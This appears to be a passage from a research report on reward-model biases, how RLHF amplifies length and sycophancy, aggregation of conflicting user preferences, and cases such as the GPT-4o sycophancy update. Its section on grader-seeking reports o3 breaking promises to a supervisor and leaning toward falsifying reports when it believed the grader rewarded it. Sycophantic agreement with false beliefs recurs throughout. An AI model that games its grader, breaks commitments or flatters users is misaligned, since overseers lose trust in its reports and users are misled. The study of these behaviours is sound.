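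On RewardBench itself, the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy barely depended on length. It was right 96.7% of the time when the better answer was longer and 95.7% when it was shorter. The answers there probably differ more obviously in quality, so style affects the model's choice less. A high rank on that benchmark is weak evidence about other biases too. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) found that, across 24 models, higher scores were not associated with less gender stereotyping.

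Correcting for length alone can replace one bias with another. For FsfairX, a reward model from 2024, an existing statistical correction raised accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% when the worse answer was more stylish, but lowered it from 88.4% to 59.6% when the better answer was more stylish. Shinoda and colleagues tried a gentler method, which found the neurons whose activity most closely followed length, bold text and three other surface features, and fixed them at their median values. This avoided the large loss of accuracy but left most of the bias in place. When the worse answer was more stylish, accuracy went from 45.7% to 47.6% for one of the smaller models and from 49.8% to 49.0% for FsfairX.

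### Newer reward models that penalise padding

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether length affects how reward models score correct and wrong solutions in school mathematics, where a solution can be padded without becoming wrong. For each problem, a language model wrote a wrong solution, averaging 184 words, and a correct one, averaging 171. It then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The researchers recorded how often five reward models scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

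They also tried to remove the effect of length from inside the reward models. Just before a reward model produces a score, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over the verbose correct solutions, did the same for the concise ones, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference gives a direction, p, that separates verbose from concise text. For any new answer they then removed the part of h that lies along this direction:

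h′ = h − (p·h)p

The reward model computes its score from h′ in the usual way, so this fix needs no retraining. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the correct solution scored higher.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Verbose, with the length direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
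| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, shows the familiar length bias. When the solutions were about equally long, it did no better than chance at identifying the correct one. Its 83.7% accuracy came almost entirely from scoring longer text higher, and removing the length direction reduced that accuracy to chance.

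The four newer reward models did worse when the correct solution was verbose. The AllenAI model lost 25 percentage points, so it often scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues think developers overcorrected when they curated their training data to discourage verbosity. Removing the length direction recovered most of the loss for three of the four models. The small gain for the fourth, Skywork-Llama-8B, was not statistically significant.

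The expanded solutions came from a single rewrite, so the objection that led Reber and colleagues to rewrite twice applies here. The fairly small language model that expanded the solutions may have introduced confusing or mistaken steps that deserved a lower score. The recovery after the repair does not rule this out, because the researchers found the length direction using solutions expanded in the same way. The reversal in the newer models is therefore good evidence that they don't simply reward length, but weaker evidence that they penalize length itself.

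The newer models were still sensitive to other features of style, such as expressed uncertainty. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five reward models, so a confident wrong answer often scored higher than a cautious right one. Removing a direction for uncertainty eliminated most of this penalty.

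The same approach failed for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model got right without a suggestion, then added a wrong answer proposed by the user. Depending on the model, the wrong answer then scored highest 24–63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement also removed useful agreement. In one set of questions, the AllenAI model accepted wrong suggestions almost as often as before (52.4%, down from 55.4%), but its rate of accepting right suggestions on questions it had otherwise got wrong fell from 78.0% to 19.6%. These models seem to represent deference to a user in much the same way whether the user is right or wrong.

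### What remains of length bias

Padded mathematics solutions are unusual, but a current reward model also tended to score longer answers higher when the answers were ordinary. To build a training dataset, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PiKa*, generated several answers to difficult prompts and had Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork-Llama-8B in the table above) pick the best and worst. Across 5,000 prompts with five answers each, length and score had a correlation of 0.31. The chosen answers were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the longest of the five was chosen 30.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

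Yin and colleagues conclude that length is not the main factor in the scores. That seems right, since a correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. But the longest answer still won about one and a half times as often as chance would predict. Some of that advantage may be deserved, because a difficult question can need a long answer.

A correlation between length and score across many prompts can also reflect differences between the prompts, because some call for long answers and a reward model may score those answers highly for reasons unrelated to length. Training depends on how the model ranks different answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation both across prompts and within them. For the four newer reward models, it was between 0.27 and 0.47 across the prompts of a general benchmark. Among 64 answers to the same everyday prompt,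 it was between −0.06 and +0.13, and among answers to the same mathematics problem it was between −0.02 and +0.03.

On the everyday prompts, one existing length correction cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length across prompts from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average within each prompt rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.116. A reward model can therefore look free of length bias on the usual measure across prompts while still favouring longer or shorter answers to the same question.

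The claim that reward models generally favour longer answers is therefore out of date, at least for open models. DeBERTa clearly did in 2023, but newer models range from mildly favouring length in ordinary conversation to penalising padding in mathematics, depending on the model and the task. The reward models used to train ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not public, so their length bias could be larger or smaller. Even a mild preference for length could make answers longer when reinforcement learning optimises for it.

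## How optimisation makes answers longer and more agreeable

A reward model that scores longer answers slightly higher affects users only once developers train a policy against it. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and because length is one of the easiest things for a policy to change, even a small bonus for length can make answers much longer.

### From a small tilt to a large change

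Suppose a starting model's answers average 100 tokens, with a standard deviation of 40, and a reward model adds 0.01 points per token. This bonus is hardly visible in a single comparison. If two otherwise equal answers differ by 10 tokens, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the longer one a 52.5% chance of winning. But the ideal trained policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), so the bonus builds up over every extra token. If lengths follow a normal distribution, the result is:

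new average length = old average length + (bonus per token × variance of length) / β

The variance here is 40², or 1,600. With β at 1, the average rises from 100 to 116 tokens. With β at 0.1, it rises to 260, a length the starting model would almost never produce.

Small length differences in preference data have also led to much longer answers in real training runs. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, used a set of conversations from Anthropic in which chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about 5%. After DPO, a model with 2.8 billion parameters wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of β produced longer answers. The data contained no upper limit on length, because a preference pair can record that the longer answer won but not the length at which an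 answer becomes too long.

### Length in early RLHF experiments

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from length. They used three sets of preference pairs:

- **WebGPT** contains people's judgements of answers to general questions.
- **Stack** contains technical answers from Stack Exchange, with users' upvotes deciding which answer counts as better.
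- **RLCD** contains chat replies that a language model wrote under instructions to be helpful or unhelpful, so nobody compared them.

Researchers trained a reward model and a policy on each of three datasets, WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, using Llama models with 7 billion parameters. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The researchers capped answers at about 256 tokens, and the averages for WebGPT and Stack might have risen further without the cap.

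Some of the longer answers were also better. When asked which of four mixtures a magnet would separate, the starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The trained policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but added more than 100 words, including a wrong explanation of how the magnet works.

To separate length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the two models' scores within each bucket. A simplified example with two buckets and invented scores shows how this works:

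| Answers | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 answers, average score 0.00 | 20 answers, average score 0.05 |
| Long | 20 answers, average score 1.00 | 80 answers, average score 1.05 |
| All | average score 0.20 | average score 0.85 |

The overall gain is 0.65 points, but answers of similar length improved by only 0.05, so about 8% of the gain remains after allowing for length. The rest comes from writing more long answers.

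In the real experiments, this share was 2% on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The weaker effect on Stack may be partly an artefact, because its starting answers were already close to the length limit and the policy had little room to raise its score by writing more.

The 2% figure is also less exact than it looks, because the trained policy wrote few WebGPT answers as short as the starting model's, which left only a small overlap to compare. When the researchers tripled β from 0.04 to 0.12, which kept lengths closer together, the share was 15%. Comparing answers of equal length also excludes any improvement that needed more words, such as adding a useful exception. The reward gains therefore came mostly from longer answers, but some of the added text may have been useful.

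The reward models in these experiments gave scores that correlated with length much more strongly than those of recent models do. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on Stack. It was close to zero for the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested on everyday prompts.

The preference pairs favoured longer answers only slightly. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the label 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. But the reward models learned little besides length. Their confidence stayed near zero for most pairs, and their confident predictions usually favoured the longer answer, even when it was the rejected one. The slight bias in the data became a strong one in the reward models, and reinforcement learning then optimised for it.

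### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues also trained policies with a reward that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

On WebGPT, the target length was 156 tokens. An answer of exactly that length earned 1 point, and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens earned 0.5. Simulated judges built from OpenAI models then compared each policy's answers with the starting model's. As a further check, the researchers sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. The table gives win rates against the starting model and average lengths in tokens.

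| Dataset | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 48% (141) |
| Stack | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did not measure accuracy or relevance, yet it did about as well as the learned reward on all three datasets. A higher win rate in a test like this is therefore poor evidence that a reward model has improved the quality of the policy's answers.

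However, length alone did not explain the judges' preferences. On WebGPT, the length-only policy's answers were just 18 tokens longer than the starting model's, but they did better than the longest-of-eight answers, which were longer. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens but the win rate fell to 53%. Rewarding length can apparently change other features of style that judges like.

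### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to reinforcement learning and three to the reward model's training data. The table gives the average answer length in tokens and the win rate against standard RLHF, where 50% means the two are equally good. A dash marks a run that failed or has no reported result.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard RLHF) | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
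| Starting model, for comparison | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Subtract points for length | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Leave out answers over a length limit | 127, 48% | – | – |
| Triple the drift penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescale the rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Balance the pairs by length | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Add pairs with an off-topic rejected answer | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
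| Train only on low-confidence pairs | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

None of the changes to reinforcement learning brought answers back to their original length, and penalising length directly worked on only one dataset. But on WebGPT, rescaling the rewards shortened the average answer by about 100 tokens and lowered the win rate by only one point. Most of the extra text there evidently did little to raise the win rate.

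Balancing the data had the most varied results. The researchers discarded pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer was preferred half the time. On Stack, the policy then wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat standard RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between length and score fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing seems to help when the pairs contain another difference that the reward model can learn.

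These models were small by current standards, and their answers were judged by simulated judges, which may have favoured length, rather than by people. RLHF also does not always lengthen answers. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, the correlation between length and score was about −0.3, and reinforcement learning did not make answers longer. A short refusal is often the safest reply, so this reward did not encourage longer answers.

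### When training increases agreement

The same reasoning applies to agreement. Suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." A model can agree or correct the mistake. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines reward tilt as the reward model's average score for agreeing answers to such a prompt minus its average score for correcting ones, so a positive tilt means that agreeing with the false belief scores higher on average.

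If optimisation is weak, the change in how often the model agrees is approximately:

change in agreement ≈ p(1 − p) × tilt / β

Here p is the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user. A positive tilt increases agreement and a negative one reduces it. The effect is largest when the starting model agrees about half the time and is close to zero when it almost always gives the correct answer.

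Strong optimisation can greatly amplify a small difference in scores. If 20% of the starting model's answers agree with the user and each scores 0.5 points higher than every correction, the ideal trained policy agrees 29% of the time when β is 1 and 97% of the time when β is 0.1.

In real data, scores vary among agreeing answers and among corrections, so the average scores may not predict whether optimisation increases agreement. Agreement increases exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections. As β falls, this average depends increasingly on the highest scores. Suppose half of the starting model's answers agree and half are corrections. Agreeing answers always score 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and 10% score 5. Corrections average only 0.5, so the average score favours agreement. With β at 5, agreement rises slightly, from 50% to 51%, but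 with β at 1 it falls to 15%. A reward model that gives very high scores to a few excellent corrections can therefore reduce sycophancy even when its average score favours agreement.

The reward model's tilt towards agreement comes from the comparisons used to train it, but judges can favour agreement in most comparisons without producing that tilt. If 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time and the other 10% win only 1% of the time, judges choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. Agreeing answers still score slightly lower than corrections on average, because the Bradley-Terry formula gives very low scores to answers that almost never win.

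To find out how common positive tilt is, Shapira and colleagues took prompts from an existing sycophancy benchmark. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user challenges the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models of up to about 7 billion parameters. The tilt was positive on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and this share was not noticeably lower for larger reward models.

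This estimate is rough, and it also means that the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. The researchers produced the two kinds of answer by telling a model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, so the agreeing answers may also have been warmer or more confident. The researchers did not control for length either. At least one prompt contained no false belief, because the user only asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

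Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the tilt predicted behaviour. They sampled several answers from a model trained only with SFT and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, the selected answer was sycophantic more often on prompts with positive tilt and less often on prompts with negative tilt. They had measured the tilt on a different model's answers, so the test used answers that had not gone into the measurement.

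They also found that a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the SFT version. Most prompts had a negative tilt, so the share of tilted prompts does not explain this. Either the positive tilts had larger effects, or the reward used to train that version favoured agreement more often.

### Two releases in April 2025

Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, because that person may hold a mistaken belief expressed in the prompt. They did not test this idea, but ChatGPT users judge answers to their own prompts when they press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. OpenAI said that the sycophantic GPT-4o update included a new reward signal based on these buttons. The ratings apply to single answers rather than comparisons of two, but training on them still rewards answers that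 users like.

OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A small change in weights can be enough to make training favour flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 points lower than a frank one, while users' ratings score it 0.5 points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the flattering answer scores 0.14 points lower overall. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores 0.02 points higher.

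OpenAI's small-scale user tests before release had the same weakness as the reward, because they relied on thumbs ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use. If users like flattery in the short term, such tests will favour a flattering model. None of the company's deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user results were positive, and later called that decision wrong.

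OpenAI described this explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and fresher data, and the company did not publish results that separated the effects of these changes. Its account is strong evidence that changes to training can make a widely used model more sycophantic, but weaker evidence that the thumbs ratings were responsible. The version OpenAI restored came from the same general process of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so that process does not always produce as much sycophancy.

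The other case is Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta launched in the same month. Meta entered an experimental version in LMArena that differed from the model it released to the public, and advertised the experimental version's score of 1417 in its launch announcement. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, only Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Willison (2025) quotes both the announcement and LMArena's statement.

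LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental model consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons. Users noticed that the public version lacked this style, and that version also ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

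The French votes described earlier help explain how style could contribute to a model's high rank. Each feature had a small association with winning, but a developer can change several at once. By those estimates, an answer two standard deviations higher in bold text, headers and length would have about 65% higher odds of winning, or a 62% chance in an otherwise even contest. The figure is probably too high because it assumes that the associations are causal and that the effect of length does not shrink as answers grow.

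Meta told reporters that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. In that reply, Meta did not explain how it tuned the model or how much of the rank came from style. But the difference between the two versions suggests that developers have considerable control over whether a model has the style that wins votes.

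### How verbose current models are

If preference training always pushed models towards longer answers, each generation would probably be wordier than the last. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) tested 76 models on YapBench, a set of 304 prompts that need only a very short answer. Some are simple factual questions, some ask for one line of code, and others are too vague to answer without clarification.

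For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that was still correct, clear and sufficient. They then counted how many more characters each model used, ignoring formatting symbols and hidden reasoning. For example, "Jupiter" is a sufficient answer to a question about which planet is largest, so a list of facts about Jupiter counts as excess. A model's overall score is the average of its median excess in each of the three categories.

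GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest OpenAI model in the test, was the least verbose of all 76 models. The table gives the scores of several model families, from older to newer versions.

| Family | Average excess characters |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 23; GPT-4 51; GPT-4 Turbo 253; GPT-4o 167; GPT-5 101; GPT-5.2 87 |
| Claude Sonnet | 3.5: 200; 4.5: 285 |
| Gemini Pro | 2.5: 540; 3: 226 |
| Gemini Flash | 2.0: 327; 2.5: 211; 3: 339 |
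| GLM | 4.5: 1,427; 4.6: 931; 4.7: 66 |

OpenAI's models became much wordier up to GPT-4 Turbo and then more concise. GLM's verbosity score fell by more than 95% in two updates, although the estimate for GLM-4.5 is very uncertain. Across the 57 models with known release dates, newer models were slightly more verbose (correlation 0.21). Release date accounts for about 4% of the variation in verbosity between models, and the correlation could be due to chance.

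A single score also hides large differences between tasks. GPT-5 typically added 8.5 characters to a factual answer but 272.5 to its reply to an unclear prompt. Grok 4.1 Fast added 263 characters to factual answers and 4 to one-line coding tasks. When a user typed only "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote several paragraphs about the element molybdenum, the baseball player Jackie Robinson and the angle at which rainbows appear.

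These results count against a steady rise in verbosity, but they do not show how much preference training contributes to it. Borisov and colleagues tested finished models and did not compare each one before and after preference training. GPT-3.5 Turbo was brief even though it dates from a period when RLHF was standard. The benchmark also leaves out questions that need a detailed answer, and the published results cover models available at the end of 2025. Prompts were sent through an API without a system prompt, so the same models may behave differently in consumer apps.

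### Graders without human preferences

Training without human preferences can also make a model sensitive to what its evaluator rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model did what it believed its grader would reward when users or developers wanted something else. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, studied four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

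A model that follows its grader and one that follows its users behave identically when both want the same thing. The researchers therefore made them disagree:

1. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents stating, for example, that OpenAI's automatic code grader prefers single quotation marks and users prefer double ones.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed.
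3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks, without mentioning the preferences.
4. They measured how much the choice of quotation marks differed between the copies, and whose preference it followed.

They repeated this for two other coding habits and also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided more with the grader on average at later stages of training, while its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some tasks but small or uncertain on others, including a set of realistic programming exercises.

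The researchers then used a task with a moral choice, in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but needs that tool to finish the work. A late stage of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents that described the grader as rewarding task completion and OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty. When the documents reversed these preferences, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early stage, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late model had already broken the promise at a rate close to 87% before it saw any of the documents, so they did not teach it to break promises. Its honesty instead depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

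The study is not direct evidence about RLHF, because the grader in these documents checks code as part of RLVR and does not represent human preferences. But it suggests that replacing human judges with automatic checks would not by itself make models follow users' wishes. It also raises the possibility that a chat model writes long or agreeable answers partly because it expects a grader to reward them. Højmark and colleagues note that chat models trained with RLHF may be most aware of what earns reward in conversation. Their tests used coding tasks and a task that put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, where the late stage was again much more sensitive to the grader than the early one. They did not test ordinary conversation, but a similar experiment could train a chat model on documents in which graders like long answers and users like short ones, then measure the length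 of its replies.

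## One reward for users who want different things

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the person judging, so training has to merge conflicting preferences into one score for each answer. How it merges them affects which users get a style that suits them.

### How a single score merges preferences

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the training data. The most obvious example is the rater's identity, since developers usually pool preference pairs from many people anonymously. The instructions a rater was following can also be hidden context.

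They prove that, with hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the 18th century. Here it means an answer's average probability of beating the alternatives:

Borda(y) = average over all z of P(y beats z)

In this formula, y is the answer and z is each answer in the pool in turn. P(y beats z) is the share of choices, across all kinds of raters, that favour y over z. An answer compared with itself counts as a tie, or 0.5.

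Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Training adjusts an answer's score, r(y), until moving it up or down no longer improves the fit to the recorded choices.
2. At that point, the answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. In symbols, the average over all z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) equals Borda(y).
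3. The predicted average rises whenever r(y) rises, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. A real reward model is a neural network that uses the same parameters to score all answers, so its ranking can differ from the Borda ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe constructed cases in which such a model gives the lower score to an answer that every rater preferred. The theorem is best read as describing the target of the training objective.

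Borda count differs from majority rule. The table gives an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, showing how much three groups of users value each of three answers. Everyone picks the answer they value more.

| Answer | 60% of users | 30% of users | 10% of users | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

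Answer A has the highest average value and beats each of the others 60% of the time. But B gets the highest score, because it beats C 90% of the time. Borda count rewards answers that most people find acceptable compared with most alternatives. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic criticism that the rule favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. A fairly long, fairly formatted answer could score well even if few people would choose it as their ideal.

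Developers often take a majority vote on each pair of answers before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, training then follows the Copeland rule instead, which ranks answers by how many of these votes they win. Answer A would come first, because it wins both of its votes. Majority voting also discards the size of each majority, so a 51% preference and a 99% preference produce the same label.

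### Mild majorities and strong minorities

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical company whose AI assistant helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather see something else, so RLHF trains the assistant to mention the grant less often. This makes the assistant slightly better for most users and much worse for students who need the grant to afford college.

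The customers giving feedback are richer than students in general, which the company could fix by asking a more representative group. But even then, low-income students might be a minority of that group, and their choices would count no more than anyone else's, however much they needed the information.

An invented example shows how the same thing could happen with length. Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer a long answer and 40% strongly prefer a short one:

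| | 60% of users | 40% of users | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Short answer | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.88 |

If everyone picks the answer they value more, the long answer wins 60% of comparisons. Its Bradley-Terry score is then about 0.405 points higher, since ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. Suppose the starting model gives each answer half the time and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58, so the trained policy gives the long answer about 98% of the time.

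Training lowered the average value across all users from 0.78 to 0.68, even though it followed the comparisons exactly. The larger group's value rose from 0.90 to almost 1.00, while the smaller group's fell from 0.60 to 0.21.

This result depends most on the assumption that people always choose the answer they value more, however small the difference. People with weak preferences tend to choose less consistently. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) instead assumes that a larger difference in value makes a person's choice more predictable. If the chance of choosing the long answer is σ(value of long − value of short), the larger group chooses it 55% of the time and the smaller group 31%. The long answer then wins only 45% of comparisons, and the trained policy gives it about 14% of the time.

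Inconsistent choices therefore carry some information about how strongly people feel. If the smaller group always picks the short answer, the long one wins overall only when the larger group picks it more than five times in six. People who only slightly prefer the long answer are unlikely to pick it that consistently.

The example also assumes that values are comparable between people, that raters have the same mix of tastes as users, and that nothing in the prompt reveals which group a user belongs to. If both groups cared equally about getting their preferred answer, the majority's choice would also be the best on average. The size of the effect depends on how strongly training optimises. With β at 1, the trained policy gives the long answer only 60% of the time, and the average value falls only from 0.78 to 0.76.

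Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a single score still ranks answers by average value when people differ, if the values individuals place on each answer vary around its average independently and in the same way for every answer. The 60/40 example violates this condition because the two groups are 0.8 apart on the long answer and only 0.2 apart on the short one. A style that some people find very hard to use would violate it too.

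Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe two populations in which everyone values answer A at 0. In one, half the people value answer B at 3 and half at −1, so B is better on average. In the other, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so B is worse on average. If people always pick the answer they value more, both populations split evenly between A and B. No training method could tell the populations apart from these choices alone.

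Gölz and colleagues calculated how large the loss can be. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any policy could achieve to the average value of the trained policy. Values run from 0 to 1, and people choose with probability σ(k × difference in value), where a larger k means more consistent choices. For large k, the distortion of RLHF without a drift penalty is at least about k. With k at 10, for example, users could get roughly a tenth of the value available. With only one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below about k/2. These bounds describe the most unfavourable populations the mathematics allows. The ratio in the 60/40 example is only 1.29, and real populations may lose even less.

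### Recording disagreement

Distributional preference learning, the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each answer a range of possible scores. One version learns a mean score μ and a spread s for every answer:

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which, like σ, turns any number into a probability. A second version divides the probability among ten fixed score levels. A wide spread suggests that raters judged an answer in conflicting ways that the text does not explain.

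The researchers also calculate r², the share of the variation in scores explained by differences between the answers. It equals the variance of the mean scores divided by the sum of that variance and the average s². A low r² is a sign that hidden context affected many of the choices.

They tested the method on preference pairs from Anthropic, labelled for either helpfulness or harmlessness. So that the prompt would not reveal which goal applied, they had GPT-3.5 relabel half the pairs using the other goal. The first version had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 on the two combined. The lower combined value revealed a conflict in the data, although the method had no information that there were two goals.

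Developers can also use the spread to avoid answers that might be very bad by some people's standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range of scores. On prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. The ten-level version, using this low-end score, did so 13.4% of the time. On ordinary prompts, it picked the more helpful answer slightly less often, 66.2% of the time compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

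This is good evidence that the method can detect a strong conflict between two labelling goals, but differences in taste for style may be subtler. In the 60/40 example, judging answers by the low end would favour the short answer, because its worst value is 0.8 and the long answer's is 0.2. That would protect the smaller group, but everyone would still get the same style. The method also cannot recover information that the comparisons lack. It infers the spread partly from assumptions about the shape of the distribution, so it is more reliable as a warning of disagreement than as a measure of how much people care.

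### How much users differ on style

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated how widely tastes in style vary, using about 115,000 English-language comparisons from Arena, the voting site formerly called LMArena. They assumed that each user has their own coefficient for each style feature, whereas ordinary style control estimates one per feature for everyone. They also assumed that most of the users' coefficients follow a bell curve, and estimated its centre and width. They adjusted for the accuracy of each answer, as judged by a language model.

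| Feature | How often the average user picks the answer with more of it | Users with the opposite taste |
|---|---|---|
| Length (one standard deviation more) | 60% | 9% |
| A table | 54% | 42% |
| Emoji | 52% | 46% |

Longer answers have a 60% win rate both on Arena and in the invented example. In the example, this is because 60% of users always choose the long answer. On Arena, about nine in ten users lean towards longer answers, mostly mildly, so a fairly long default goes against fewer people's tastes than the example implies. Users are much more evenly split on tables and emoji, so a default that uses them often will displease many people.

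The 9% is a rough estimate because it depends on the assumed bell curve. Arena voters also choose to take part, and may have unusual tastes. The researchers could not track individual voters across comparisons, so some of the apparent variation between people may come from the same person wanting different things on different days.

PRISM does have several conversations from each participant. In that data, Chen and colleagues found that people differed consistently in how they weighted several features of answers, especially length. This is better evidence of preference heterogeneity, meaning stable differences between people in which answers they prefer. But most participants had about six conversations, too few to estimate any one person's preferences well.

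### What near-identical answers hide

Preference data can reveal a difference in taste only if the candidate answers differ in the relevant way. Someone who wants two sentences cannot express that preference by choosing between two 400-word answers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied this problem as it applies to values, using nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

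Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose one of four answers to each. One answer was a default response from Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers selected the other three to express contrasting values. Most sets of answers contrasted either secular with traditional values or personal freedom with economic and physical security. The researchers also had 21 language models write open-ended answers to the same prompts and used GPT-4o to judge which values those answers expressed.

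People's choices varied widely within every country, but the models' English answers almost all leaned strongly towards secular values and personal freedom. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range. That figure is weaker evidence than the models' lean and probably overstates the mismatch, because each person's score came from a small number of choices. If people chose at random, their scores would average near the middle, and chance alone would put many of them outside the models' range.

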